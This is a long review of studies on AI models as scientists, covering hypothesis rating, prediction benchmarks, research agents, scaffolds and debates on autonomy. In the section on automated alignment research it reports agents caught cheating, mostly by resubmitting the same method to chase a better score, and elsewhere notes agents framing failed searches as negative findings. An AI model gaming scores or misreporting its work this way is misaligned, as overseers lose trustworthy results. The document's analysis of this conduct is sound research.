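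Nobody rated the scientists' own hypotheses, so the ratings can't show whose ideas were better. An extra point for probability raised scientists' willingness to pursue a model's idea about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Models were poor substitutes for these raters. When three models scored the same hypotheses, the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35.

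In *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, Ding and Li (2025) had ChatGPT-4 play the scientist in a simulated molecular genetics laboratory and pursue a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It made only incremental discoveries, missed anomalies in its results and was overconfident about its success. Most working scientists would also fail to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, though. GPT-6 Astra's investigation of the paused force in the glass room also suggests that newer models can sometimes notice an anomaly.

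### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people test research ideas to see whether earlier ratings of those ideas matched how the research turned out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language processing. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from an expert or the agent.

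Other reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone tried them. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The experts' final lead is less certain. It is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but four or five reviewers scored each project, and scores for the same project aren't independent. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore shows that the model's early advantage disappeared, but leaves open whether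 the experts' ideas were better.

Differences in effort could explain some of the drop. People spent an average of 94 hours on the model's ideas and 113 on the experts' ideas, although the model's ideas may have needed less work. Random assignment and blind reviewing make most other explanations unlikely.

Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. This is a problem for any study that relies on experts' opinions of untested ideas, including the one by Bao and colleagues. The ratings they collected are good evidence of what scientists would like to work on, but don't reliably predict which ideas would succeed.

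### Predicting results

Predictions are easier to score, because an experiment has already settled the answer. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced BrainBench, a test in which neuroscientists and models were given two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 experts. The team counted the version whose words a model gave higher probabilities as its choice, so the models didn't have to state or explain one.

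*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, with 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had no internet access and scored between 14% and 26%. Experts who answered questions in their own subfield scored about 20%.

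Guessing works much better on BrainBench than on SciPredict, so these scores don't mean that models got worse after 2024. A guess between BrainBench's two abstracts is right half the time. In SciPredict, only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options, and the others required a number or a written answer. Guessing would get roughly 10% to 13% of all SciPredict questions right, and the weakest model did little better.

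The experts were much better than the models at knowing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they judged impossible to predict without running the experiment to about 80% on results they judged very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever rating they gave. The experts averaged 20% overall, so no more than about a fifth of their answers could have been for results they rated very predictable.

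A laboratory could still use this ability. The models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated predictable, so scientists could help decide which of a model's predictions to trust.

Models may still have the information to judge whether their predictions are right. In BrainBench, models were more often right when one abstract was much less surprising to them than the other. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked models to state a rating from 1 to 5, and a model may report its uncertainty poorly even if its internal probabilities are informative.

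Experts also struggle to predict which ideas will work in AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers predicted which idea in each of 45 pairs had performed better. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about chance, while a system built for the task was right on 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, a 95% interval around the system's score runs from about 50% to 77%. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction, much less than most people would spend choosing a project.

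### Weighing evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues showed models up to 16 results from related experiments and had them state the probability that a hypothesis was true. A hypothesis might be that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell, and the related experiments might test the same drug in other cells. The 96,000 hypotheses also covered the genes that cancer cells need to survive and the genetic variants linked to human traits.

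Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would assign the higher probability to the true one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But when the team scored the models' probabilities by their average squared distance from the truth, neither model did significantly better than a forecaster who always answered 50%.

The main reason was that the models' probabilities were too low, partly because of how the test was designed. Igoe and colleagues had selected the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. A biologist would normally expect a randomly chosen drug to have no effect on a randomly chosen gene, so a low starting probability is sensible without information about the selection. When the models were told to start from 50%, their probabilities improved somewhat, but they ranked the hypotheses less accurately.

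Another measure avoids this problem by using only how far each new result moved a model's probability. The models tended to move too far. Suppose a result justifies moving from 50% (even odds) to 67% (two to one). A model that moves to 80% (four to one) has treated the result as twice as strong as it is.

The experts' only role in this study was to rank kinds of evidence by relevance. In the drug experiments, the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which bear only indirectly on a single gene. The experts made no forecasts, so nobody knows whether they would have overreacted too. The order of the results affected the models' answers, but the task with multiples of three showed that order affects people too.

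The models tested by Igoe and colleagues overreacted to results, whereas the agents studied by Ríos-García and colleagues often left results unused. One likely reason is that Igoe and colleagues showed a model one result at a time and asked for a new probability, while an agent in the middle of a project has to identify without prompting which results matter.

### Why predicting, proposing and choosing are different skills

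A good forecaster doesn't necessarily choose good experiments. Suppose a drug weakens a signal from some cells, either because it temporarily blocks a receptor or because it kills the cells. A forecaster can confidently predict that a higher dose will weaken the signal further, but both explanations predict this, so the experiment wouldn't help decide between them. Washing the drug away would be more useful, because the signal should return if the drug only blocked a receptor and stay weak if the cells are dead.

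The result of washing the drug away is harder to predict, which is part of why the experiment is worth running. If an experiment has two possible results and a researcher is correctly 95% sure of one, it can provide at most 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if both results are equally likely. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself, since a coin toss is also unpredictable but would reveal nothing about the drug.

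Before anyone can choose the washing experiment, someone has to think of the possibility that the drug kills the cells. Proposing that hypothesis can be useful even if it is probably wrong, because it changes which experiments are worth running. Tests of prediction usually supply the experiment and sometimes the possible answers, so they don't measure the ability to propose hypotheses.

Results from several studies suggest that a model can have one of these skills without the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas impressed reviewers until people tried them, so a model can produce attractive ideas without being able to predict which ones will work. Kuroki and colleagues got models to write better predictions about chemical mechanisms, but the models did not identify more of the mechanisms. Good probabilities can still help a program choose experiments. Igoe and colleagues trained a model to judge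 evidence, then used a calculation of expected information gain to turn its probabilities into choices. This method gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best of the leading commercial models did when asked to choose directly.

### Answering an open research question

A complete research project requires all of these skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed in character.

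For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then reviewed the two papers on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results. Their reviews of the literature impressed the authors, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The trouble came from the decisions that followed:

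- **Which data to use.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, which both reviewers considered a serious flaw.
- **When to drop a hypothesis.** The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detection agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours.
- **How to respond to criticism.** Reviews by other AI systems raised many of the experts' objections, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
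- **When to start again.** Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the early hours, although the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance.
- **When to stop.** Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The early rejections are a different mistake from the one in the number games, where models ran tests that couldn't refute their guesses. The agents' experiments were so small that they could easily fail even if the hypothesis was right. As with the keys that sometimes failed, one such failure is only weak evidence against a hypothesis. In both cases the models trusted a weak test too much. After its six failures, the detection agent argued that no such method could exist, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

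Stopping too early looks more familiar, since GPT-6 Astra also left the glass room with most of its turns unused. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. The agent did find a real dataset that suited the question, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution.

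Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews so others can check their conclusions. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a negative finding.

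The comparison with humans is also limited because no researcher was given the same six days. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing. The result therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not how a person would have done under the same limits. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the main objections concerned the agents' choices and the agents hadn't used all the time they had. That inference is reasonable, but an experiment with a longer deadline would be more convincing.

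### Improving a score

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad habits out of smaller models, such as deceiving users and agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents worked on each habit for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could also read one another's results.

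For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten habits. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about one of the habits. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. On all seven habits, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

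Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If the agents worked at an even pace for the full 48 hours, they had made about 20 attempts when they overtook the researchers.

The scoring made a single attempt especially risky. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the three to five benchmarks, or if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven habits, every human idea scored zero. A researcher who saw a zero might have fixed the problem with a small change, as the agents could.

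Whoever makes more attempts is also more likely to get a high score by luck, as with the noisy measurements of proteins. The team caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method, apparently in the hope of a better score. The agents' gains weren't just luck, because their top methods also beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark for all ten habits. But the comparison with the researchers used the benchmarks on which the agents had been trying to improve their scores.

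The team also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This comparison is more informative than the main one because both groups of agents could test and revise. But all the agents began by reading a survey of methods from published research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

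The agents' ideas were often similar to one another. Of their methods for reducing the habit of agreeing with users, 98% trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in. An AI judge nevertheless rated the winning methods for two habits as slightly more novel than the researchers' ideas (39 against 36 out of 100, and 42 against 41). These differences mean little because they are small and models agreed only weakly with scientists about novelty in Bao and colleagues' study.

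Claude Opus 4.8 therefore failed at one kind of research and succeeded at another within about a month. The score probably explains much of the difference, because an agent that chooses a poor method soon finds out and can try another. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also received plenty of criticism, but it didn't show which change would improve the paper. The standards also differed greatly. Chen and colleagues' agents only had to beat untested ideas, which conference reviewers might well have rejected too.

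## Prompts, training and procedures that narrow the gap

Most open research questions lack the kind of score that helped Claude Opus 4.8, so researchers have tried other ways to help models, such as advice in the prompt, extra training, and software that makes a model follow a procedure. None of these studies had people attempt the same tasks alongside the improved models, so the results show how much the models improved but not whether they caught up with people.

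### Two prompts from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two kinds of advice on their number game that psychologists had developed for people doing the 2-4-6 task. One, "think in opposites", is to pick one feature of the example triple, build a triple that is the opposite in that respect, and test whether it also fits the rule. If the opening triple is 12, −36, −36, which has two equal numbers, the model might try 2, 4, 6, which has none. If that triple fits too, equality probably doesn't matter.

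The dual-goal prompt labels triples that fit the hidden rule "DAX" and all others "MED". The model has to state a rule for each label, and the feedback after a test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The logic of the game is unchanged, because the MED rule is the opposite of the DAX rule. But a triple that breaks the model's current DAX rule is now an example of the other category it has to find a rule for.

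These are the shares of games that each model won:

| Model | Reasoning | No advice | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 34% | 48% | 58% |
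| Qwen3-32B | On | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | On | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | On | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | On | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The abstract reports that the prompts raised rule discovery from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match the average for only the six models with reasoning. Across all eleven rows, the average rises from 32% to 39%.

The dual-goal prompt lowered success for three of the five models without reasoning, although Llama's drop was only one game. Qwen3-32B fell from 26 wins to 8, and all 8 came from its first guess, before it had tested anything. Without the prompt, its first guess had been right in 18 games, so the prompt caused part of the drop before testing began. A model that answers immediately may do worse when it has to write two rules at once.

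With reasoning on, both prompts generally led to more negative tests, but that may not be the main reason they helped. Advice to think in opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate by 9 percentage points but barely changed its ratio of negative to positive tests (0.36 to 0.37). When the three Qwen3 models had a list of 12 candidate rules, the same advice roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models but barely changed how often they won. Jhaveri and colleagues think this shorter game left little room for improvement. The advice may also help mostly by getting models to consider alternative rules, which the list already supplied.

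The effect also varied widely between types of rule, which the average doesn't show. On rules about plus and minus signs, the dual-goal prompt raised QwQ-32B from 7% to 73% and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 40% to 93%. On rules about properties such as being prime, four of the six reasoning models did worse with the prompt, and QwQ-32B fell from 76% to 52%. A model looking for a MED triple may try a negative number early, which would help with sign rules but little with other rules. Each model played only 15 games on sign rules, so the figures for those rules are uncertain.

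Jhaveri and colleagues then tried thinking in opposites on a causal machine with four or eight objects and three possible rules: AND, OR, and a rule requiring exactly one blicket to be present. Average success rose by 9 points among the reasoning models and by less than 1 point among the others. More than half of the 9 points came from Qwen3-32B, which went from 57% to 86%. The team couldn't use the dual-goal prompt here because a claim like "objects 1 and 3, and both are needed" has no clear opposite, and neither would many scientific hypotheses.

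### Training the habit into the model

A prompt has to be written for each task, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the habit permanent. A "teacher" model played 1,600 games with the opposites prompt, which produced 72,000 examples of choosing a test. A "student" model then learned to imitate those choices, including the reasoning before them, while seeing only the ordinary prompt. The examples covered lost games as well as won ones, and left out the teacher's guesses about the rule. All the models in this table played with reasoning on and without advice:

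| Model | Number game | Causal machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 21% | 32% |
| Trained on its own games with the advice | 35% | 34% |
| Trained on Qwen3-32B's games without the advice | 44% | 36% |
| Trained on Qwen3-32B's games with the advice | 59% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 41% | 57% |
| Trained on its own games with the advice | 64% | 77% |

In the number game, the small model gained 23 points from copying a larger model that had received no advice, and another 15 when the larger model had received advice. Much of its improvement therefore came from copying a better model rather than from the advice. The test rules did not appear in training but were similar to the ones that did ("all odd" instead of "all even", for instance).

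The causal machine is a harder test of whether the habit carries over, and only Qwen3-32B made a statistically significant gain on it, from 57% to 77%. The small model's gains there were not significant, even for the version that had nearly tripled its success in the number game. The untrained Qwen3-32B did better still, at 86%, when given the opposites prompt.

The last test used competition mathematics. After each wrong answer, the model was told it was wrong and could try again, up to five times. This time the small model benefited from training on its own games. It eventually solved 60% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, up from 33%, and 40% of a second set, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B's gains were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because it already solved most of the problems it could.

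So each model carried the habit over to one new task and not clearly to the other. The mathematics scores include the first attempt, so they aren't a pure measure of self-correction. The study also didn't train a version of each model on its own games without the advice, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from practice at reasoning over many turns. In the mathematics test, somebody tells the model that it is wrong, which seldom happens in research.

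### Listing explanations and eliminating them

The number game suggested that models test narrowly because they have few alternatives in mind. GX-Chen and colleagues addressed this directly on the causal machine. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a set of different hypotheses, each as a short program that predicts whether the machine will be on.
2. Ordinary software runs every program on all the results so far and removes any hypothesis that got one wrong.
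3. The model sees the survivors and chooses an action that could disprove them.
4. If no hypothesis survives, the model writes new ones.

Suppose the list contains the hypotheses "object 6", "object 1 or object 2" and "objects 0 and 7 together". The model puts objects 0 and 7 on the machine. The software removes the third hypothesis if the light stays off, and the first two if it comes on.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the disjunctive bias as a skewed starting belief, in which the model produces OR rules far more readily than AND rules. Because the model is not allowed to repeat a hypothesis, it runs out of obvious ones and has to list less obvious ones, which then count as much as the rest. With eight objects, results improved as the initial list grew from 16 to 96 hypotheses, and the difference in accuracy between AND and OR machines disappeared. The model wrote the list itself, unlike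 the menu of candidates in Wellocate, so it could evidently produce AND rules when it was made to continue.

However, the prompt told the model to consider only rules that require one or all of the blickets, which are the two rules the game used. An ordinary agent with the same hint might also have improved. The software, rather than the model, also works out what each result rules out, which GPT-4o had done badly even with conclusive evidence.

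Strict elimination also needs reliable results. If a machine works only 70% of the time, the true hypothesis has a 17% chance of surviving five tests in which it predicts "on". The method Piriyakulkij and colleagues used for Zendo avoids this by lowering a hypothesis's weight after a failed prediction instead of deleting it.

### Separating two parts of a scaffold

Newer models may not need this help on ordinary machines. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the possible rules were AND and OR, and the model solved every ordinary machine without a scaffold. They therefore made a harder machine whose rule changes without warning. For example, it might need A and B together at first, then only C after three successes.

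Their scaffold has two parts. One is a graph of four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, weighing the evidence and verifying the answer. The agent always sees which stage it is in and what to do there. The other part is a set of monitors. A smaller model reads the recent steps and scores, from 0 to 10, how strongly they suggest that a rule that used to work no longer does. If the score is 6 or more, the scaffold adds a new stage with a message that the rule appears to have changed and an instruction to test the objects again.

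Each version of the agent played 110 games with this machine:

| Agent | Correct answers | Stopped just as the rule changed | Correct when it saw later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 96 (87%) | 12 | 79 of 81 (98%) |
| Graph only | 85 (77%) | 24 | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| Graph and monitors | 98 (89%) | 10 | 94 of 96 (98%) |

Agents with the full scaffold won two more games than agents with no scaffold. The significant difference that Alderete and colleagues report is between the full scaffold and the graph alone. Agents with only the graph did worse than agents with no scaffold, although this difference could be chance. Most of the errors came from an oddity in the scoring. An agent that stopped right after the third success gave a rule that had been true until then, and the scoring counted it as wrong.

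Alderete and colleagues therefore focus on games in which the agent saw at least one activation after the change, a measure they adopted after noticing the problem in earlier runs. In a first trial, when the new rule needed three objects together, the full scaffold got all of these games right, compared with 80% for the bare model. In a larger follow-up, they attribute 94% of the gain in accuracy to the graph. The monitors kept agents from stopping too soon.

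The distinction is useful because an agent that stops early needs a different remedy from one that misreads its evidence. But the designers knew that the rule would change and wrote a monitor for it, so the agent didn't have to think of that possibility itself. They also wrote monitors for machines where the order of the objects matters and for machines that work only 70% of the time. The scaffold gave no reliable benefit on either, so even when designers anticipate a problem, the model may not be able to solve it.

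### Inquiry as a classroom exercise

Teachers give similar help to students who are learning to experiment. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) adapted this help for a game with 174 hidden equations. The model sets the values of three to five variables, sees the output, and tries to find the equation, which uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

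In the unguided version, the model chooses when to experiment, think or propose an equation. In the guided version, it must change one variable at a time, describe how the output changed, and propose an equation after a fixed number of readings. A checker with access to the true equation then marks the proposal right or wrong. If it is wrong, the model gets another cycle, up to three in total. The guided version allows slightly fewer readings than the unguided one, so extra data can't explain its results.

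The checker is a large advantage, and Knežević and colleagues usefully tested it separately. These are the shares of equations found without worked examples:

| Model | Unguided | Checker only | Guidance and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.0% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% |
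| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

Guidance added much more than the checker did for most of the models, but GPT-4o's whole gain came from the checker. Guidance also helped less when models had worked examples. After seeing three of them, Qwen2.5-32B found 24.7% of the equations with only the checker and 25.3% with guidance as well.

With guidance, the share of experiments in which the models changed a single variable rose from 22% to 92%. Yet when Knežević and colleagues supplied readings already collected this way, the results were mixed. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 4.6% to 10.3%, while GPT-4o fell from 21.8% to 16.7%. As with the causal machine, having good evidence wasn't enough if a model couldn't work out what the evidence implied.

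All seven models are old, and none is a reasoning model of the kind that gained most from Jhaveri and colleagues' prompts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how guidance would affect current models. A laboratory also has no checker with access to the correct answer.

### Better records and better conclusions

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which is meant for research questions without a known answer. It is partly a response to the finding by Ríos-García and colleagues that agents often leave evidence unused. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason for shelving one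 that it can't test further. The registry keeps every change. In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a test, and marked it as refuted.

GPT-5.5 used the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a particular simulation program favors, and why. In one comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi ran two agents three times each, one with the protocol and one that makes and revises plans but has no registry. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. The agent with the protocol usually updated a belief right after getting evidence.

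The design nearly guarantees this result, since only one of the agents had a tool for recording beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that a prompt asking for beliefs might have produced some updates too. The comparison shows that GPT-5.5 follows the protocol, but counting steps can't show whether its explanations were any better. The agent with the tool did check its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. Finding out whether the protocol helped would require testing the planning agent's rules the same way.

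Better records don't automatically lead to better conclusions, just as better written predictions didn't help the models in Kuroki and colleagues' study identify more mechanisms. But a person can use the records to spot possible problems. In the published records, every hypothesis that started with confidence above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have judged well, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so the threshold offered little protection against overconfidence in them. A researcher could use the registry to find those hypotheses and order a tougher test. The pattern would be hard to notice in an ordinary log.

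### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

These results need not conflict with the finding by Ríos-García and colleagues that the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. A scaffold can account for a small share of the variation and still produce a useful improvement.

In the number game, for example, the six models with reasoning played with no advice and with each of the two prompts. Differences between models account for about 78% of the variation in success and differences between prompts for about 18%, yet the prompts raised average success by 14 points. Without Gemini-2.5-Pro, by far the strongest model, the models' share falls to 53% and the prompts' share rises to 41%, mainly because the remaining models are more alike.

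Ríos-García and colleagues compared two simple scaffolds. Neither makes the model list rival explanations, look for a case that would break its rule, or revisit a hypothesis when a result contradicts it, so their 1.5% figure isn't evidence about procedures that do.

They are right that ability matters, however, and how well the remedies work depends on it. The dual-goal prompt helped models that could reason and hurt some that couldn't. Only the larger Qwen3 model clearly carried its training over to the causal machine. Takahara and Mizoguchi also tried their protocol with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, and found that more capable models made fuller use of it. But a strong model may have little left to gain, as with Sonnet 4.5 on the machine whose rule changed to a single object. The procedures seem to help most when a model can carry out the steps but doesn't take them unprompted.

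Nobody has yet tested whether a registry or a list of hypotheses to eliminate helps on the tasks where Ríos-García and colleagues saw the weakest reasoning. An experiment could repeat their ion and molecule identification tasks with the same models and budgets, giving some agents the original scaffolds and others one of these aids. Scoring both the answers and the traces would show whether the agents reach better conclusions or only keep better records.

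## What the gaps imply for letting models make research decisions

A laboratory can use a registry of hypotheses to see what its agent believed, but someone still has to decide which of the agent's choices to accept. That is hard when an agent reaches a good answer through a poor process, as when agents named the right gene after Zhang and Li had deleted the data for it. Researchers disagree about how much the process matters when the answer is right.

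### Whether a good result needs a good process

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the process behind a result matters a great deal because it determines whether the result is justified, and a belief must be both true and justified to count as knowledge. In 53% of the traces they labelled, and in 63% of those from tasks that require hypotheses, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. Missed links in the labelling may inflate these figures. If such an agent identifies a molecule correctly, its user has little reason to expect it to get the next one right.

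In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that models are useful assistants but dispute that they can run a whole investigation in the natural sciences. One reason they give is that published papers leave out most failed experiments, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn when to abandon a hypothesis. Another is that training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar answers. The paper isn't independent evidence that agents seldom revise their beliefs, because it relies for that claim on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, with which it shares two authors.

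Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, focus more on how agents choose what to try. In their example, an agent investigating a new material can generate many different hypotheses, test them in arbitrary order and add the failures to its notes. Or it can keep several rival hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show under each of them, run the most informative experiment, and use what it learns to choose the next one. They call only the second approach curious, and they argue that current agents mostly follow the first.

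Amayuelas and colleagues argue in part that a model's weights stay the same while it works, so new observations change only the text in its context. That seems less important than whether the agent chooses experiments for the information they will provide. In Kuroki and colleagues' study, the tool that computed expected information gain chose better experiments than every model, even though its program never changed either. Amayuelas and colleagues also allow the predictions to be stored outside the model, for instance in a list of hypotheses.

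Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test that could settle whether a particular agent is curious. Researchers would offer the agent several actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plan to starve a reaction of substrate looks like that kind of choice, but one example doesn't amount to a test. For agents whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", a weaker claim than the one in their title.

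The usual reply to these critics is that scientists can come to trust a result after the fact. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) separates discovery, how scientists arrive at an idea, from justification, how they evaluate it. Scientists have found ideas through accidents and dreams, and they don't reject a well-replicated result because of how it began. Ríos-García and colleagues say that the process can't justify such results, which leaves open the possibility that a replication could.

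The reply works for any result that somebody checks. It doesn't help a laboratory that wants to rely on the agent's next result without checking it, because one confirmed answer is weak evidence about an unreliable process. It also doesn't address omissions, because replicating a result can't reveal an experiment that the agent never proposed.

### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics is the easiest case. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, either accepts the proof or shows where it fails, often within seconds. Bisht and colleagues therefore don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics. Checking code with good tests is similar but somewhat less reliable, because tests cover only the situations their author thought of. Even a verified proof might prove a slightly different statement from the one the mathematician intended.

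Even a score that is easy to check may show only that a method works in the test setting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a project in which agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But another experiment found that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

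Checks in the natural sciences are usually slower. Bisht and colleagues point out that a standard quantum-mechanical calculation for a new material takes hours and gives only a rough guide to whether the material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months. GNoME, Google DeepMind's program for predicting crystal structures, proposed 2.2 million of them, and other laboratories had independently made 736 by the time the work was published. Nobody had tried to make most of the rest, so the small number made doesn't show that the others were wrong, but it does show that a program can propose materials much faster than laboratories can check them.

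An ambiguous anomaly is even harder to check, because checking it requires more research. Suppose a battery material conducts ions much less well than a simulation predicted. The sample may contain an impurity from heating, the boundaries between its grains may be slowing the ions down, or the simulation may be wrong. A reviewer can't tell from the agent's report which explanation is right, and each one calls for a different follow-up experiment.

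A laboratory can hardly ever check its choice of research direction directly, because it doesn't see what it would have found if it had chosen another. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI pushes researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. In the battery example, a program can search for materials with high conductivity, but people have to decide whether conductivity is the real obstacle or whether the material will be too hard to manufacture. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6%. Each of those scientists may have chosen sensibly, in which case checking individual projects wouldn't have revealed that the range was narrowing.

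Checking also becomes less reliable when an agent makes many attempts and reports only the successful one, which may have passed by luck. Repeating the successful test on new data guards against this. Bisht and colleagues also suggest that agents should register every hypothesis publicly before testing it, which software could do automatically. The reviewer could then see how many other attempts there had been, though the test would still need to be repeated.

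### People reason badly too

A second reply to the critics is that human scientists also ignore evidence and cling to favourite ideas. Results from the number game and the causal machine mostly support this for individuals, but nobody knows how working scientists would score on the measures that Ríos-García and colleagues used.

Bisht and colleagues answer that the right comparison is with science as a whole, which corrects individuals through peer review, replication and damage to the reputations of careless researchers. This is a fair description of science, but it doesn't separate models from people as sharply as they suggest, because a laboratory can send a model's result to the same reviewers and replicators as anyone else's.

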